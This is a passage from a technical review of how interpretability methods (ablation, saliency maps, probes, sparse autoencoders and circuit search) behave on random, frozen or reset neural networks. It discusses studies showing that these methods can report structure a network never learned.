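| Decimal addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Frozen-QK can still form an induction head and retrieve because training shapes the token vectors to suit the random query and key matrices, as it does in Zhong and Andreas's random transformers. The Frozen-QK paper also proves that one Frozen-QK layer with an MLP and enough heads can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs.

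MixiT can't do this because its attention pattern doesn't depend on the input. It fails at looking things up but succeeds at addition, parentheses and sentiment, so the last three tasks require information to move between positions, but which positions it comes from need not depend on the input.

Memorization depends more on the MLPs. On a list of random associations, the standard model reached 100% accuracy, Frozen-QK 69% and Frozen-MLP 19%. Freezing the MLPs also halved the number of trainable weights, but Frozen-MLP stored less even per trainable weight, at 1.13 bits compared with 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.98 for the standard model.

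When only the embeddings and unembedding were trainable, accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with 16. The tokens' final vectors became more alike with depth, as the theory of rank collapse predicts. MixiT, whose mixing matrices are designed to prevent this collapse, scored 100% at all three depths.

In Frozen-QK, every other weight had all of training to adapt to one particular set of random query and key weights. Replacing that set with new random values after training would presumably break the induction head, just as fresh weights broke the fully connected digit classifier. These results therefore do not imply that someone could randomize the query and key weights of a finished language model without harm.

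Zhang and colleagues found that training ResNets with most blocks frozen at their starting values raised the error much less than resetting the same blocks together after training. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, freezing the blocks raised the error from 8.40% to 11.74%.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a related mismatch without using random weights. Its models normally learn to fill in hidden words, and a temporary switch to next-word prediction improved them. Freezing the lowest eight layers during that switch cut the average score from 61.6% to 59.3%, so the benefit seemed to depend on changes in those layers. But the changed layers worked only with the later layers trained alongside them. Copying the changed low layers into a model that had not made the switch gave worse results than either original model.

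### When zeroing and randomizing disagree

*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) treats resetting weights to their starting values as a milder form of setting them to zero, because the starting values average zero. That average holds over many draws, but any single random layer still produces a nonzero output, which can help or harm the network.

For example, suppose a network has to tell whether an input vector has length 1 or 2. Layer A has 1,000 ReLU neurons with independent random weights of variance 1. The next layer averages their outputs and answers "2" if the average exceeds 0.6. The average is about 0.40 for inputs of length 1 and 0.80 for inputs of length 2, whatever the random weights are, so re-randomizing layer A does not reduce accuracy. Zeroing layer A makes the average 0 for every input, so the network always answers "1" and is right half the time if the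 two lengths are equally common.

Layer B belongs to a different network, in which the other components give the correct answer a lead of 2 logits and B adds another 0.2. Zeroing B leaves every answer correct. But if fresh random weights make B add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the lead, the lead becomes negative on about a quarter of inputs.

| Accuracy | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
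| Trained | 100% | 100% |
| Zeroed | 50% | 100% |
| Fresh random weights | 100% | 75% |

Randomization alone would suggest that B matters and A does not, while zeroing would suggest the opposite. The network needs A, but only for a property that any wide random layer has. It hardly needs B, which hurts performance only when it adds noise.

A layer's apparent importance can depend on the intervention used to test it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when transformer layers were deleted one at a time, only the first was crucial. By contrast, *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating layer 11 of the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M raised perplexity by 63,419%, while ablating layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. These studies used different models as well as different interventions, so comparing them doesn't isolate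 the cause of the different results. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares copying one layer's weights over another's with exchanging the two, and finds that apparent redundancy depends on the method, although both methods agreed for GPT-2 Medium.

Combining the interventions permits narrower conclusions than any one of them:

| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Starting weights are harmless, fresh weights are harmful | The network can do without most of what the layer learned, but relies on its particular starting values |
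| Fresh weights are harmless, zeroing is harmful | The network uses the layer, but generic mixing or a typical output size is enough |
| Both fresh weights and zeroing are harmless | The layer is idle on this task, or other parts compensate |
| Freezing at random values during training is harmless | The other parts can learn the task around it, which leaves open what it does in a normally trained network |

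Even the first row needs careful interpretation when training has barely changed a layer's weights, because resetting them then hardly changes the network. If zeroing hurts performance, mean ablation can help show whether the network needed information about the input or only a constant.

### Self-repair after ablation

Compensation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the part may be important in the intact network. Most of the evidence for compensation comes from ablation.

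*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in the language model Chinchilla 7B as it completed factual statements. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the logit of the predicted token when all other layers' outputs are held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. If later layers also depend on the ablated one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers it was smaller.

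Two kinds of response explained the difference. After the ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training and had been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

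Some self-repair needs no learning. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text and found that the final normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit of 15, removing it leaves 14.5. Scaling that up by 2% gives 14.79, so the ablation lowers the logit by only about 0.21.

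A random network would do the same. In the earlier calculation with 25 independent vectors of equal length, removing one shortens the sum by a factor of √(24/25), and normalization enlarges the rest by 2%. Zero ablation is especially prone to this because it puts nothing in place of what it removes. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, the scaling was in the direction of repair on every token after zero ablation and on 91% of tokens after resampling. Repair also varied greatly from token to token, and they concluded that it was unlikely to have a single explanation.

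In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree that anything switches on after an ablation. They argue that some components always oppose the signal, and that their opposition weakens when the signal does. To test this, they used pairs of true and false statements and changed the signal of one or two key neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a component that always opposes the signal should change linearly with it. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

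*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the name task's backup heads as dormant. Removing the three main Name Mover Heads lowered the correct name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues then ranked heads by how much more damage their removal did once the main heads were gone. This ranking scored 0.94 at separating the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads and not to damage in general.

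The two accounts disagree about whether the backups in the intact model are inactive or already opposing the answer. Ahmad and colleagues' straight-line evidence is strongest for true-or-false statements, and their rule does not cover every head in the name task, so some backups may still work as Gong and colleagues describe.

Repair also seems to weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models and compared the results at the point where the direct loss was 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than the entire loss, mostly because heads that suppress the answer suppressed it less. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The larger model had much less suppression to reduce, and its other heads also compensated less.

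Gupta and colleagues also damaged weights directly, which is closer to randomizing a layer. They rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54. Compensation can therefore hide damage to weights as well as the removal of outputs, at least in a small model. Fully random weights would be a harsher test because they also add noise to the rest of the network.

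## Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders applied to random networks

Some ablation experiments remove layers or heads, which the architecture defines. Many others remove something that another method found first, such as the pixels a saliency map highlights, the direction a probe reads, or a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. If that method finds much the same thing in a random network, what the experiment removes may depend little on training.

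### Saliency maps that survive randomization

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it matters to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and computed a new map for the same image at each stage. By the last stage no learned weights remained, so a map that explains the trained model should have changed a great deal.

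| Method | What it computes for each pixel | After randomization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How much a tiny change in the pixel would change the class score | The map changes |
| GradCAM | A coarse map of the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their gradients | The map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel's value (integrated gradients first average them over fainter copies of the image) | The image stays recognizable, but the signs of the scores no longer match |
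| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Gradients with negative values discarded at every ReLU on the way back (Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by GradCAM) | The map hardly changes |

Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize its training images, yet its guided backpropagation maps still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

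Multiplication by the input explains some of this. An MNIST digit has a background of zeros, so multiplying the image by pure noise still gives a map in the shape of the digit. Convolution also contributes. Take a network with one random 3×3 filter that slides over the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is then

Σ aₖwₖ.

The sum runs over the nine filter positions that include the pixel, wₖ is the filter weight that falls on the pixel at that position, and aₖ is 1 if the ReLU is active there and 0 otherwise. In a uniform patch, the nine positions are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, only some of them are active, and the gradient changes. A single untrained filter can therefore produce an edge map, which is easy to mistake for an explanation because edges often outline the object the classifier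 identifies. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for the one-filter network and only suggest that something similar happens in deeper ones.

### Whether the test itself is sound

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. If a photograph has one object in the middle, the correct map for the trained model highlights that object. A random network's map may highlight it too, so the two maps can agree even if the method works perfectly. They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the model learns and which images the researcher tests.

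They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation maps from the trained networks differed visibly from the random network's in all three tasks, and in the second and third they highlighted the relevant object. These were example maps judged by eye, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model.

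The similarity measure is a separate problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common index of how alike two images look. One factor in SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps and is almost zero when they are uncorrelated, so a method that returned fresh noise for every model would pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they do well. In the original results, Adebayo and colleagues list GradCAM among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

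Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map *should* partly survive randomization from the top. The lower layers stay intact until randomization reaches them, and any information they discard remains unavailable to the layers above. Regions with large activations also tend to keep contributing more. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs feed one neuron, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. By their theorem, random Gaussian weights give the second group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more. When they randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

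Neither critique undermines the basic requirement that a method for explaining a model must respond to changes in the model. Binder and colleagues accept randomization as a yes-or-no check but object to using it to rank methods. There is also some agreement on which methods respond. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every image method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomization. This fits the original finding that guided backpropagation, which modifies gradients, failed the check on ordinary images.

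The result most relevant to ablation is that two tests disagree about guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues ablated the input by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image, one after another, with blurred copies, and measured how far the classifier's score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation substantially outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but it does worse than all three on the randomization test.

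Both results can be correct. In a photograph of one object, a map of edges mostly marks the object, and blurring the object should lower any competent classifier's score. The blurring shows that the classifier depends on those pixels, but a random network's map might have selected many of the same ones. One could test this directly by blurring the pixels that the random network's map selects and measuring how far the *trained* classifier's score falls.

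### Probes on random encoders

A probe that predicts a property from a network's activations shows that the property can be decoded from them. Researchers have used probes to compare trained networks with random ones for years. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Conneau and colleagues (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019), whose probes recovered information from randomized representations of text with surprisingly high accuracy.

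Some false findings of this kind are easy to fix. *The Dead Salmons* passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and correlates sentiment with each of the main directions of variation in every layer. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level, but about one in twenty would be by chance alone, and a standard correction for multiple testing would remove them. A probe that predicts the sentiment of new sentences from a random network's activations is a harder case, because the activations do contain that information.

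The paper reports three probing experiments, each using 100 randomized copies of the model as the null distribution. A trained layer beats the null only if almost none of the copies score as well as it does.

The first used linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the average of each sentence's token vectors at each layer of BERT. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer. But they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers. Probes can predict sentiment from a random network because it gives a word like "terrible" roughly the same vector each time. The average then reflects which words the sentence contained, and the probe learns which words go with which sentiment.

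The probe had only about 900 sentences to learn from in each round of testing, and each averaged vector has 768 numbers. With so little data, its accuracy is noisy and a real advantage of the trained model could go undetected, so this result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

In the second experiment, the probes predicted the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences. Trained BERT beat the null only in the middle layers, and by a much smaller margin than it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict the tag by recognizing the word. Here too, the other layers contain the information, but it is no easier to read from them than from random layers.

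The third experiment followed up a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their name tokens in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Probes on the embeddings alone, before any layer, had an R² of about 0.45, meaning they accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random attention layers and MLPs, R² was still about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random copies.

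The difference between the trained network and its random copies is very reliable but fairly small. The random copies give nearly the same R² as one another, so even a slight improvement over them is highly statistically significant. A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would credit its layers with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings.

The two BERT experiments and the Pythia experiment also used different random controls. The BERT copies were random throughout, so any gain over the null reflects everything that training contributed. The Pythia copies kept their trained embeddings, which already contained geographical information learned from text. Their R² of 0.38 therefore reflects how much of that information the random layers preserve, not how much a wholly untrained model would contain.

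### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers called latents, almost all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Researchers treat each latent as a candidate feature and often ask a language model to describe the inputs that activate it.

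Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with its untrained checkpoint and with two re-randomized versions, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that no token had a consistent vector.

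Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description based on examples of text that activated the latent. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, using only the description, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The trained and random models got similar scores in many settings, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reproduced the activations followed the same pattern. The results also held with ten times as much SAE training text, and with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents. In one test on the 1-billion-parameter model, a deliberately poor SAE with a tiny dictionary reproduced the activations much worse than the standard one, but its latents scored about as well. The score is therefore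 a weak test of both the SAE and the network.

The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest model than for the larger ones. The size of the dictionary may explain this. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE on the largest model has about five latents per token, while one on the smallest has too few for every token to have its own.

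Many latents in the random models responded to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by taking the passages that activated each latent most strongly and calculating the entropy of its activation across different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, and in the control it was high everywhere.

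The relation between entropy and score also differed between the random and trained models. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description predicted its activity. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still scored well, as one would expect if those tokens shared a meaning.

One latent from a random version of the largest model responded to the token "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark. Another responded to "lat" in the web address of the Los Angeles Times, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. In each case, the contexts share a string of letters but no meaning. By contrast, a latent in the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

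### Why random layers preserve sparse structure

Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many possible ones, plus a little noise. In matrix form, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise.

Multiplying an input Dz by a weight matrix W doesn't change the sparse list z. The output is still a sum of a few directions, now columns of WD, so an SAE may be able to find them whether W is trained or random. Text already has this kind of sparse structure because each position contains one token from a large vocabulary. A residual stream also carries a copy of the embedding past every layer.

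This argument covers only multiplication, so Heap and colleagues tested a random two-layer MLP with a ReLU on artificial data. Each data point combined about five of 512 features in a 256-dimensional space. They measured how few active latents an SAE needed to reproduce the data. It needed far fewer for this sparse data than for Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. After both had passed through the MLP, the difference was much smaller, because the SAE could now reproduce the noise with few latents too. A random MLP can therefore create the appearance of sparse structure as well as preserve existing sparse structure. The same MLP also made real word vectors easier to reproduce with few latents.

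Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main results. The control with inconsistent embeddings favours preservation, at least for the description scores. Its activations pass through many MLPs, but any sparsity these create was not enough to raise the scores much above chance. The random models had a consistent vector for each token, which the control lacked. The comparison is not exact, however, because the control's layers were trained rather than random.

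### The dispute over single-token features

Some interpretability researchers replied that these results shouldn't worry anyone who examines the features themselves. "Active on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to write and to check, so a dictionary full of single-token latents will score well. On this view, the similar average scores result from a flaw in the scoring method and are not evidence about whether SAEs work on trained models.

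Earlier comparisons support the reply. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others they could not interpret. Their automatic scores separated the trained model from the random one well. Heap and colleagues relate this to their own smallest models, whose random versions also scored relatively low.

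Using SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found considerably more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so a latent for the token looks like a latent for a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and it depends on the positions of several pieces, which a model has to work out from the earlier moves. There is no reason to expect a random network to do that in a form an SAE can find.

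The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The first version of the paper, in 2025, was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version Heap and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 focuses on metrics, and it states that SAEs on trained models may well find meaningful features. The reply explains why the random models score well, and the entropy results confirm much of that explanation. But the explanation does not make the average score sufficient evidence of meaningful features. A researcher who reports that most latents have accurate descriptions still has to show how many of them are more than token detectors.

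### Dictionaries that hardly learn

Heap and colleagues randomized the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the opposite. They kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
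- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They tested these on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, using 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active at a time. The table gives results for one common type of SAE. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reproduces the activations. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most informative latent for a concept, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures how well editing latents changes one fact while preserving others. For example, after they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", the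 model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

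"Match" overstates most of these results. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline is best on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The editing score is also hard to interpret because it averages two parts, one for whether the intended fact changed and one for whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would get no credit on the first part and full credit on the second, for a score of about 0.5, which is close to the frozen decoder's 0.55. At a later layer of the same model, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so that comparison provides little evidence about learned features.

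The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that performs comparably on editing, and it is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting value, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Each dictionary entry can therefore move substantially towards a useful direction, and the encoder can learn when to activate it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any entry, but a latent doesn't need to match a feature that closely to be useful.

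A tighter limit gives a fairer test. If each dictionary direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine with any direction at right angles to the starting one can be at most about 0.31. Under this limit, explained variance dropped to 0.69 and the probing score to 0.64, while the editing score was still 0.68. Good editing therefore needs only a modest amount of learning in the dictionary. The editing test also trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer, so some of the success may come from that selection, as with the supermasks in random image classifiers.

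Their experiment on artificial data gives stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show an SAE has found the true features, because here those features are known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, one type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

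### What ablating such a feature can show

Researchers ablate a latent by subtracting its contribution (its value times its dictionary direction) from the residual stream and running the rest of the model. Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe detects and tests whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Both methods test whether the model *uses* what was removed, which descriptions of latents and probe accuracy do not.

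Suppose removing a latent for the token "trainers" from a trained model stops it from continuing sentences about shoes correctly. This shows that the model's predictions depended on that direction. But Heap and colleagues found a latent for the same token in the twelfth layer of an untrained Pythia model, so such a signal can exist before training. Training must have added the way later layers respond to it. Calling the latent a learned feature would attribute the learning to the wrong part of the network, much as it would for the random attention heads that Zhong and Andreas steered by training only the embeddings.

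An ablation effect also doesn't establish that the dictionary has the right direction. Suppose later layers read one direction, and the researcher removes the whole component along another direction whose cosine similarity with the first is ρ. This removes a fraction ρ² of the signal along the first direction. The table shows what this implies for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

| Direction removed | Cosine with the direction the model reads | Share of the signal removed |
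| --- | --- | --- |
| The same direction | 1 | 100% |
| The most a soft-frozen entry can lean towards a direction at right angles to its start | 0.6 | 36% |
| The closest of 73,728 random directions | about 0.09 | under 1% |
| A typical random direction | about 0.02 | 0.04% |

Ablation can therefore distinguish a direction that the model uses from a random one, even if the researcher searched a large random dictionary for the best match. This fits the poor editing score of the fully frozen decoder. Ablation is much worse at distinguishing the right direction from one that is only partly aligned with it, since removing a third of a signal can change an answer. If the dictionary entry is wrong, some of the damage from subtracting it may also be due to spoofing.

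The model may still use the information a latent represents even when removing that latent has no effect. A dictionary with several latents per token can spread a token's identity across them all, and information that a random layer would preserve can often be read from many directions. Later layers can also compensate for the missing latent, as they do when attention heads are removed.

Latents that respond to different tokens with a shared meaning are the best candidates for ablation, because Heap and colleagues found them in trained models but not in random ones. If removing such a latent changes the output in the way its description predicts, and removing other latents of similar strength does not, the researcher has evidence that the model learned the feature and uses it.

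## Circuits found by ablation in networks that lack the behaviour

A circuit search tries many ablations and keeps the combination that works best. Supermasks found this way gave untrained networks the ability to classify images, though searches over heads or connections are less able to create new abilities. Researchers have tested how far these searches can still do so by searching networks with shuffled weights, and by searching trained networks for behaviours they lack.

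### How the searches choose

Conmy and colleagues compared three search methods. Each needs a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a matched set of corrupted prompts that do not. For the name task, a corrupted prompt uses three different names instead of repeating one. To evaluate a candidate circuit H, they give every connection outside H the value it takes on the corrupted prompt. They then measure how far the resulting predictions are from those of the full model G, using the KL divergence D(G‖H), which is zero when the predictions are identical.

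Their own algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests one connection at a time:

1. Start with H as the whole network, and visit its components from the output back to the input.
2. Temporarily remove one of the connections into the current component, which gives a smaller circuit H′.
3. If D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) is below a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise put it back.
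4. Go on to the next connection, using the circuit as it now stands.

ACDC keeps more connections when the threshold τ is lower. On the name task, τ = 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 connections, including some to heads outside those 26. The order of testing can also affect the result, because each test runs on a network that earlier removals have already changed.

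The second method, subnetwork probing, gives every component a mask value m between 0 and 1. The component's output becomes m times its normal activation plus (1 − m) times the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to reduce D(G‖H), with a penalty for keeping many components. The method then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

The third method ranks components by importance. If C(x) is a component's output on the normal prompt, C(x′) its output on the corrupted one and F the measure of performance, its importance is the average of

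|(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C|.

This method uses the gradient in the intact network to estimate how much the replacement would change F. The researcher then keeps the k highest-scoring components.

Mask learning has the most freedom of the three methods because it can find combinations of removals that work only together. Ranking has the least because it scores each component once, never tests a combination, and leaves only k to choose.

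### Searching a reset network

Conmy and colleagues tested whether the methods would find circuits that do not exist. They used a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The task was induction: after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, the model should copy "ley" from the earlier "Dursley". They shuffled the model's weights to make a reset network, which can no longer do induction.

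They then searched the reset network for circuits whose predictions matched those of the *trained* model. Matching the reset network's own predictions would not have tested anything, because a circuit that keeps every connection matches them perfectly.

All three methods came much closer to the target when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one, so their circuits depended on something that shuffling destroys. But with zero ablation, mask learning and ranking could also improve the reset network's fit. Mask learning could also do this to some extent with corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues concluded that mask learning and ranking are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that are not there.

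The search may have improved the fit by removing noise rather than by assembling a working induction circuit. The reset network keeps its trained embedding and unembedding, which can predict common next words by themselves, while its shuffled heads add noise. Setting those heads to zero removes the noise, which should be enough to bring the predictions closer to the trained model's. Replacing the heads' outputs with their values on a corrupted prompt only swaps one kind of noise for another. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the results and would explain why ranking could fit the reset network despite its lack of freedom.

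If so, the two methods have different weaknesses. The problem with ranking is probably zero ablation rather than the amount of searching. In mask learning, the search itself may also contribute, since it fitted the reset network somewhat even with corrupted prompts. ACDC did best, although the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

A method that finds no circuit in a reset network can still find the wrong circuit in a network that has the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the connections in hand-made circuits from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the name task, it scored 0.87 with corrupted prompts but only 0.54 with zero ablation. For two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it scored 1 on both with zero ablation but only 0.68 and 0.20 with corrupted inputs.

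The results also depend on what the search optimizes. When the searches maximized the logit difference on the name task instead of matching the model's predictions, some small circuits reached a difference of more than 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. A circuit that performs so much better than the model is a poor description of how the model works.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used learned masks at a much finer scale. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. They used the mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss when all other nodes are mean-ablated. The nodes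 are individual neurons, single attention channels, and the points at which layers read from and write to the residual stream.

Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues also deleted only the circuits' nodes, which severely damaged performance on the tasks.

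A later replication, using weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although less clearly on one of the three tasks. It also found that zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, and used zero ablation from then on. Its criticisms therefore apply most directly to the zero-ablation variant of the method.

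One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she" to match the name. The replication then replaced the correct answers with nonsense: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the full model to do this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

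The model already distinguishes male from female names, so the search for a mask only had to link that distinction to two arbitrary words. A circuit diagram is supposed to reveal links of this kind in the model, but here the search created the link.

Circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model:

- **Attention.** In the full model, a head used for the pronoun task attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. It still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else.
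- **Roles of nodes.** One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Another responded negatively to female names after pruning, but positively to male names before.
- **New prompts.** In a simplified name task, the model completed phrases like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the first person. The prompts used for pruning always named a man and a woman, so a circuit could use either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's.

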